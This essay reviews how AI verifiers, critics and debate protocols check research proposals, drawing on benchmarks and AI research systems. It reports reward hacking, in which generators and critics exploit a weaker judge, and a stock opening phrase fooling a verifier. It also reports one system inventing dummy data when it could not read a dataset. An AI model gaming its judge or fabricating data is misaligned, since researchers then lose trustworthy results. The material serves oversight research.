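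Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless ran every plan through VAL, the validator that Stechly and colleagues had used for Blocksworld. A better generator produces fewer invalid plans, but users still need to know whether a particular plan with several hundred steps is valid. An AI verifier is a poor substitute for VAL when the generator is rewarded for fooling it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a test in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase got a large Llama model to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average.

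### What each outside check settles

The rules of Blocksworld define exactly which plans are valid. Few research proposals have such rules, so an outside check usually settles a narrower question than whether the proposal is sound. The table ranks four checks by how much they settle.

| Check | What it settles | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | Whether the formal statement captures the intended claim |
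| Program run | The program gave this result on these inputs | Whether the tests cover what people need |
| Experiment | An effect appeared in this setting | Whether it would appear elsewhere, and whether the measure reflects the goal |
| Expert ruling | A qualified person accepted or rejected the argument | Whether the expert is right |

**Proofs.** Proof-checking software such as Lean verifies every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the author or read a long argument. But somebody first has to translate the claim into formal language. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when a model writes the formal statements and chooses which cases to cover, Lean checks only the proofs of those statements.

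Suppose someone formalises an ELK proposal and defines an "honest" reporter as one that gives the right answer in every training case. A model might prove that the proposed training always produces an honest reporter, and Lean could confirm the proof. But the human simulator also meets this definition, so the theorem would be true but useless. A reader could notice this from the definition alone, which is much easier than checking the proof, but no software would detect it.

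**Program runs.** Tests can be incomplete, like the ones in the previous section that contained no decimals. If the critic writes the tests, they also include its misunderstandings. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs run mechanically, but they apply the model's idea of a correct solution. Depending on the model, they accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score.

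A correct result also doesn't validate the reasoning behind it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut. For instance, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving an interval when the problem was meant to test a piece of analysis. Each step is correct, so a checker that looks for faulty steps may miss the shortcut. This matters for research proposals because people usually want to reuse the method on problems whose answers they don't know.

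**Experiments.** An experiment can expose a mistaken belief even when everyone involved shares it, including the generator and critic. To test an ELK proposal, researchers could train a small model to predict doctored camera footage, keep their own record of the tampering, and check whether the reporter reveals it. A failure would be strong evidence against the proposal. A success would show that the method works where people know the truth, but researchers would still have to judge whether it works where they don't. Held-out benchmarks reduce the risk that a method merely fits the visible tests, but they don't remove the need for that judgment.

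**Expert rulings.** Experts can judge things that no program can, but they disagree and make mistakes. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians answered each of 319 multiple-choice medical questions. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Each clinician agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither did.

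The researchers had mostly chosen questions where GPT-4's answer differed from the official one, so the set was unusually hard and may contain a disproportionate number of wrong official answers. The clinicians also read GPT-4's answer, which may have influenced them. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149 questions, but on 57.6% of the remaining questions after learning that the model did poorly on them. An expert who reads the AI's argument first is therefore not a fully independent check.

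### Debate before a judge

An argument about an untested idea may have no proof, program or experiment to check it against, and people may be unable to follow it well enough to judge it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to check such arguments. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater submits a large change to a piece of software, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a library, and the answer depends on which version of the library is in use. The debate has reduced a question nobody could check to one the judge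 can settle by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

This works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. A dishonest debater can undermine that by breaking an easy question into many hard subclaims. The honest debater may know that one of them must be false, but not which one. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to address this problem. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable and loses. They proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover.

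The new rules also reject some correct arguments. An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims, and some true claims may have no such argument. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect until three of the authors found and fixed the error.

Experiments suggest that debate helps some judges and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a model propose solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, and a critic agree or disagree with them. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge did much better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no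 difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they rely on a debate. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

Debate may be more useful in training, where a generator learns to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic (the same model in another role) raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, to 74.7%, and kept accuracy near that peak for much longer. Training on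 the true answers reached 77.3%.

In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, until it won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

Human judges benefit from debate too, although they remain easy to influence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing. It started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Hearing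 from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 participants to read AI debates and decide who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactics swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

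All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the judges couldn't be scored otherwise, so we don't know how well debate works on open research problems. The debaters were also often copies of one model, as in the Kenton and Carro experiments, and a flaw that both copies miss will probably never reach the judge.

Debates seem most useful when they end in a point that the judge can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes this the explicit aim. The AI advisers cooperate rather than compete, reducing their disagreement to simpler points the judge can verify, much as MirageCheck turns two conflicting answers into a question about the image. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 12.9%.

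### Measuring a critic with planted flaws

Even if nobody can check a new proposal directly, people can check its critic. They can plant flaws in work they understand, mix it with sound work, and count how many flaws the critic finds and how many sound pieces it wrongly rejects.

*FindTheFlaws* collects material for such tests in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions. Specialists, most with doctorates, then edited most of the drafts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. For the programming problems, GPT-4 inserted bugs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that the programs failed. The medical solutions contain GPT-4's own mistakes, which clinicians identified and described.

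In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues scored models separately on telling flawed solutions from correct ones and on naming the actual flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed solutions but worse at naming the flaw. The best model named the first error in 69.1% of the flawed science solutions. When OpenAI's o3 also had the correct solution, it named the error 78.5% of the time, so models miss some errors that they can identify when given the correct solution.

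The hardest test used explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40.1% of them, compared with 26.4% for human programmers. These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. A critic should still get credit for a planted flaw only if its objection describes that flaw, because otherwise a critic that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

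A small test can't show that a critic rarely misses flaws. Suppose the critic catches all 20 flaws in a test. If its true miss rate were *m*, the probability of a perfect score would be (1 − *m*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 13.9%. So at 95% confidence, the miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. If the critic had missed one of the 20 flaws, the rate could be as high as 22%.

The table shows what a perfect score implies about a proposal the critic passes. As in the running example, it assumes that 10% of proposals are sound and that the critic passes 90% of those. It also assumes that each unsound proposal has a single flaw.

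| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance of soundness after a pass, at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 42% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 67% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 91% |

These limits apply only to flaws like the planted ones. Testing the critic on twenty variations of one arithmetic slip gives little evidence about whether it would notice a mistaken assumption. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planting flaws is somewhat artificial and that models trained to deceive may make different errors.

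Another reason natural flaws may be harder to catch than planted ones is that they include mistakes nobody has recognised yet. Tests with planted flaws leave these out, because whoever plants a flaw has to know that it is one. The generator's own failed proposals are better test material, as long as an experiment, a proof or a later discovery has shown what was wrong with them.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

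*Capture–recapture* estimates how many flaws are left in a particular proposal, whereas planted flaws measure how well the critic finds flaws. Biologists use capture–recapture to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Software engineers adapted it to code and design reviews, treating each reviewer's list of defects as a catch.

Suppose one critic finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second critic found 4 of the first critic's 10, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all flaws, its 8 must be 40% of the total, so there are 20:

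estimated total = first critic's flaws × second critic's flaws / flaws in common = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the critics found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain. If 7 flaws had appeared on both critics' lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 7 ≈ 11.4. The critics would have found 10 + 8 − 7 = 11 of them, and almost none would seem to be left.

The estimates are rough because the numbers are so small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's corrected formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. The formula yields 18.8 and 11.4 for the two cases. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four reviewers for a suitable estimate.

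False objections distort the estimate in the other direction, making it too high. Suppose each critic reported two imaginary flaws that the other did not. The real counts would be 8 and 6, with 4 in common, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 12. Somebody therefore has to decide which objections are valid, and which describe the same flaw, before doing the calculation.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the critics find flaws independently. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others, but no version can count flaws that none of the critics can see.

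Suppose the proposal has 20 flaws, but 9 of them rest on a mistaken belief that both critics share, so the critics can find only the other 11. If they independently find 10 and 8 of these, they should have about 10 × 8 / 11 = 7.3 in common. This matches the second case above, where the estimate was 11.4 and the work seemed almost finished. The estimate is accurate for the 11 flaws the critics can find but omits the other 9.

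The estimate is also too low if the critics tend to miss the same hard flaws, just as Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs tended to fail on the same hard inputs.

Song's experiment with planted errors shows how large the effect can be. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so capture–recapture estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35 = 102. The two models found 85 different errors between them, which would leave about 17 unfound, but 65 of the 150 planted errors remained. The errors were spread over 30 pieces of work, some of which were probably harder to review than others, and this also increases the overlap.

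A small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a large one doesn't show that the critics have found most of the flaws, because they may just be alike. Planting known flaws of several kinds in the proposal before the critics see it helps to estimate how many they miss. If the two critics with 7 flaws in common catch only 6 of 10 planted flaws between them, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones too. The 11 real flaws they found would then imply a total of about 18, rather than the 11.4 estimated from their overlap, and more if the real flaws are harder to see than the planted ones.

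## What happened when research systems criticised their own ideas

Several AI research systems already propose ideas, criticise them, and turn the survivors into experiments or papers. A good result may be due to the critic, but it may also come from a strong generator, from people who picked the best candidates, or from luck. To credit the critic, researchers need to know how the surviving ideas were later tested and how well the same system performs without the critic.

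### Denario's idea hater

Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *The Denario project*, describe a research assistant made up of many AI agents, most of them language models with specialised instructions. A user describes a dataset or a problem. An agent called the "idea maker" proposes a project, and another called the "idea hater" criticises its feasibility, scientific value and relevance to the data. In the quick version, the two agents go through three rounds and the idea maker then revises the idea once more, all in about 15 seconds. The slower version takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar:

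1. The idea maker proposes five ideas.
2. The idea hater criticises them.
3. The idea maker picks two and improves them.
4. The idea hater criticises those two.
5. The idea maker picks one and writes it up as a title and five sentences.

By default, Denario's slower version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the idea maker and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the idea hater, so the critic comes from a different model family. The developers say they chose the models by trial and error, without a systematic evaluation.

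The idea hater can recommend dropping an idea, but the idea maker makes both selections, and one idea always comes out, even if all five are poor. In the quick version, the idea hater never sees the final revision. The surviving idea is therefore the one the idea maker selected after reading some objections, which is weaker evidence than approval by a critic that could have rejected every idea.

An agent can then check the idea against the literature. It searches a database of papers and decides whether the idea is new, already done, or in need of another search. If several searches find nothing relevant, it concludes that the idea is new, so a poor search can make an old idea look original.

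Other agents then plan the project, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Running the analysis checks the idea against outside evidence, provided the data are real. Denario sometimes failed to read a dataset and invented one so that it could continue. The developers now usually tell it not to create dummy data.

Experts in each field scored the finished papers and commented on their strengths and weaknesses. These scores can't isolate the idea hater's contribution, because a paper also depends on the plan, the code and the writing. Someone could measure that contribution by running the idea maker alone with the same computing budget and having experts compare the two sets of papers without knowing which was which. The developers usually limit a different critic, the agent that reviews Denario's work plans, to one round because they found that further rounds often made the plans too complicated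 to be effective.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Criticism has a much larger role in Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist states a research goal, and a Generation agent writes hypotheses. A Reflection agent then reviews them in several ways:

- A quick review, without any tools, discards hypotheses that are clearly flawed or unoriginal.
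- A full review searches the literature for evidence and earlier work.
- A "deep verification" review splits a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and judges each one separately. If one is false, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or could survive a repair.
- A simulation review works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for ways it could fail.

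A Ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner. The winner's rating rises under Elo, the rating system used in chess, and new hypotheses start at 1,200 points. The agent compares the leading hypotheses through debates of several turns and the others in a single turn. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders but leaves the originals in place, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea without outranking it.

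Finally, a Meta-review agent summarises the recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. This could lead the Generation agent to write hypotheses that merely suit the critic, but Gottweis and colleagues say it uses the feedback selectively to avoid that. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 models, so the system was largely criticising its own work, with the help of web searches.

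Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones, but the ratings came from its own tournament. In a small comparison, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random order would give an average of 2.5. If the experts gave no ties, the other three systems averaged about 2.55.

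### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Researchers later tested some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory, which is a much better test than a rating. The largest set concerned existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cancer cells. Three inhibited the cells, and the other two had little or no effect.

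The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and only KIRA6 worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-cancerous control cells. But two other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells were. The published results for the two unsuccessful drugs come from the line that was least sensitive to KIRA6.

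Other tests had similarly mixed results. Of seven drug combinations the system proposed, five worked better together than expected in one leukaemia cell line and three in another. In a study of liver scarring, experts selected three of the system's top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

These are real successes, and three out of five may be very good for a difficult problem. But the reported experiments include no comparison group of hypotheses that the critic had rejected or ranked low. If two out of five low-ranked drugs would also have worked, the ranking added little. Experts chose which candidates to test, so their judgment may explain some of the success. The samples are also tiny, and three successes in five tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

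The best evidence for Co-Scientist's ranking comes from a single case. A research group had discovered how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance spread between bacterial species, but had not yet published the finding. Given only minimal background, Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism, and its critic ranked it first.

### Switching parts of the critic off

Gottweis and colleagues also tested parts of Co-Scientist separately. For the Reflection agent, they compared reviews with and without web search, but they do not report running the whole system without the agent. They used questions with known answers, including 200 research problems from recent biology papers.

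Search made a large difference to judgements of novelty. The researchers gave the Reflection agent ideas from published papers, which were not new by definition. Its average novelty score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. With search, the average correctness score rose from 7.4 to 8.46, but this is weak evidence of better judgement. All the ideas were supposed to be correct, so a more lenient reviewer would also have given them higher scores.

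A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen correct idea above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, search raised the Reflection agent's AUC only from 0.643 to 0.651. On the problems from biology papers, which are closer to real research, its full reviews had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing. Adding the Meta-review agent's summary of recurring problems raised the AUC to 0.597.

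Revision may also have helped. When a revised hypothesis ranked first on a multiple-choice question, it was correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrevised hypothesis. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11.

*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested critique more directly by switching a critique-and-revise loop on and off. A model read the literature and drafted a hypothesis. With the loop on, it then imagined carrying out the proposal, criticised its novelty and feasibility separately, read more and revised. A small Qwen model scored 0.61 points higher on a 10-point scale with the loop on. The scores of two versions of DeepSeek-V4, which are much stronger models, changed by +0.14 and −0.06, differences that could easily be due to chance.

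The average gain across models also disappeared when Mo and colleagues compared the loop with a baseline that used the same amount of computing. In the samples of reasoning they read, the strongest models already seemed to be checking novelty and mechanisms without being told to, so an explicit critic may repeat work the generator has done. However, the scores came from three AI critics and might not reflect an improvement that only people would notice or a later experiment would reveal.

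### A reviewer that comes last

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which runs its Automated Reviewer only after it has written a paper. The system first lists research ideas with a plan for each and drops any that are too similar to papers it finds. It then writes code and tries many variants of the experiment over four stages, starting each stage from the best result of the previous one. After the system writes the paper, a model writes five reviews of it, following the guidelines of a major machine-learning conference, and makes a final decision to accept or reject it.

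This critic can use the results of the experiments, which is a great advantage over judging an idea alone. But because it runs after the experiments, it can't save any of the work spent on a bad idea.

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on human-written papers whose conference decisions they knew. They compared its results with those from a study of how consistently human reviewers judged submissions to a similar conference. The last two columns below are calculated from their published error rates, using the formulas from earlier sections.

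| Reviewer | Accepted papers passed | Rejected papers passed | Sensitivity (d′) | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| AI, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| AI, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | 1.6 |

The model may have seen decisions on the older papers in training, so the 2025 results are the fairest test. In those results, the AI was as good as human reviewers at telling accepted papers from rejected ones but much more lenient, so a pass from the AI is weaker evidence than a pass from a human reviewer. Conference decisions are also an imperfect measure of soundness, as the low consistency of the human reviewers shows.

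With the organisers' consent, the researchers then submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers for human review at a workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions. Reviewers knew some of the papers came from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned for any that passed. The other two fell short of the threshold, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

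The acceptance is evidence about the generator, but it doesn't show that the critic worked. People filtered the system's output at every stage and chose the three submissions because they fitted the workshop's topic, had working code that implemented the idea correctly, and were properly formatted. The Automated Reviewer's score was not one of the criteria.

Other systems use reviews to revise their work as they go. *AI for Auto-Research* describes one called ARIS, which ran more than 20 experiments overnight and raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. ARIS also removed claims that its evidence did not support, which improved the draft regardless of the score. The higher score is harder to interpret because ARIS was revising the draft in response to reviews.

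### Ratings before and after the work

A critic usually has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes all such judgements as proxies for the idea's eventual scientific value. Carrying out the idea is a more direct test, but it takes far more resources, and the result also depends on how well someone implements it.

Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto show how much the two kinds of test can differ. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers in natural language processing reviewed ideas from other experts and from an AI system without knowing the source. They gave the AI's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. The AI's ideas seemed slightly less feasible.

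*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) then assigned AI and human ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

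The models that wrote those ideas are now more than two years old, and current ones may do better. But human experts formed the mistaken first impressions, and AI critics are usually judged against such experts. A critic that matched the experts' first ratings perfectly would have rated the AI's ideas higher, though many of them turned out less impressive in practice.

High agreement with human reviewers can also be less meaningful than it sounds. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to rate the novelty of 600 conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Its scores for the novelty of the problem and the method were within one point of the human reviewers' scores on 94% to 97% of the papers that had a score to compare. But the scale had only five points and the average scores were close to 3, so a critic that always answered 3 would be off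 by more than one point only when the reviewers' score was 1 or 5. Exact agreement ranged from 43% to 58%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash derived the reviewers' scores from their written comments, so the same model produced both sets of scores being compared. Zhou and colleagues also had the judge score whether a proposal was valid and feasible, which matters more for soundness, but they had no human scores to check those judgements against.

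The judge in *IdeaScientist* raises a similar problem. Liu, Tao and colleagues trained a system based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to write research proposals. It scored up to 5.9% higher than general-purpose agents using stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the judge was also Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers checked their measures with other evaluations and human annotation, which reduces the concern that the judge favoured proposals from its own model. But none of these scores depended on carrying out a proposal.

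### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE*, a 2026 Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, comes closest to testing criticism of an ELK proposal. It measures whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The proposals describe experiments, so they are more concrete than most ideas about ELK.

For each of 45 research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, and a grader based on the same model kept 20. An AI agent, with some human feedback, reduced these to three, favouring proposals similar to ones that human researchers had written. Opus 4.6 then wrote ten new versions of each, and an AI judge picked the best version of each proposal, leaving 135 in total.

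Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the results from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 2 meant surprisingly good for a model but weak for a human. Of the 1,071 ratings, including those the researchers revised after discussion, 524 (49%) were 1 or 2. A proposal could therefore pass this much AI selection and still seem weak to an expert.

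The researchers often disagreed with each other, too. At first, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, while others had different expectations about how well a technique would work or put different weight on importance and novelty. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their ratings in pairs and then kept only comparisons where one researcher was highly confident and saw a difference of at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

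The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, the only one distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Its score could still be luck, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right. Two other results make luck less likely. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs left after the researchers removed the four most repeated proposals.

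Models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. The probability a model assigned to one proposal being better could also change by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals was swapped.

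The benchmark is small, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. More importantly, the labels are opinions about written proposals that nobody carried out, so a model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with a researcher. But the results agree with those of Ho and colleagues, whose models, given an ordinary prompt, passed most of the weak research plans they saw. The results also suggest that if one AI grader has already selected the proposals, asking another model to choose among them may add very little.

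### When a model can run the experiment

The models in TASTE had to choose between proposals that nobody had tried, whereas The AI Scientist gets the result of each experiment before it chooses the next one. Yamada and colleagues found that its papers scored higher when it could try more experiments, although the scores came from the Automated Reviewer.

An experiment can correct a bad guess. Suppose a model picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time. If it has to choose without testing them, it is wrong 40% of the time. If it can test its first choice, and the result reliably shows whether that idea was the better one, it can switch when it was wrong and always end up with the better idea. This takes 1.4 experiments on average, compared with 1.5 if it picked the first idea by tossing a coin. The model's mediocre judgement therefore only adds a little computing.

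Over a longer project, interpreting each result well and choosing a useful next step matter more than the first guess. A model could be good at this and still be poor at ranking two untested proposals. The Claude agents that Wen and colleagues assigned to work on weak-to-strong training received a score after each attempt, so they had results to interpret.

Experiments are not always enough, though. An experiment can show that an idea is poor, but somebody still has to think of a better one, and the AI Scientist's common failures included naive or underdeveloped ideas. It also sometimes implemented the main idea incorrectly. *AI for Auto-Research* likewise warns that AI-written code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. When the implementation is wrong, researchers can learn little about the proposal from even good results.

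The written conclusions also need checking, because a fluent paper can contain claims that its evidence doesn't support. More experiments would not necessarily fix this, because a paper can misreport even a correct measurement of how well a method works.

The newest model in TASTE came out in July 2026, so the benchmark's published scores may not show how well later models judge proposals. If later models scored close to 77%, poor judgement of untested proposals would seem temporary. If they still scored near 60% while getting better at research with feedback, it would be more likely that skill at learning from experiments does not carry over to judging untested ideas.
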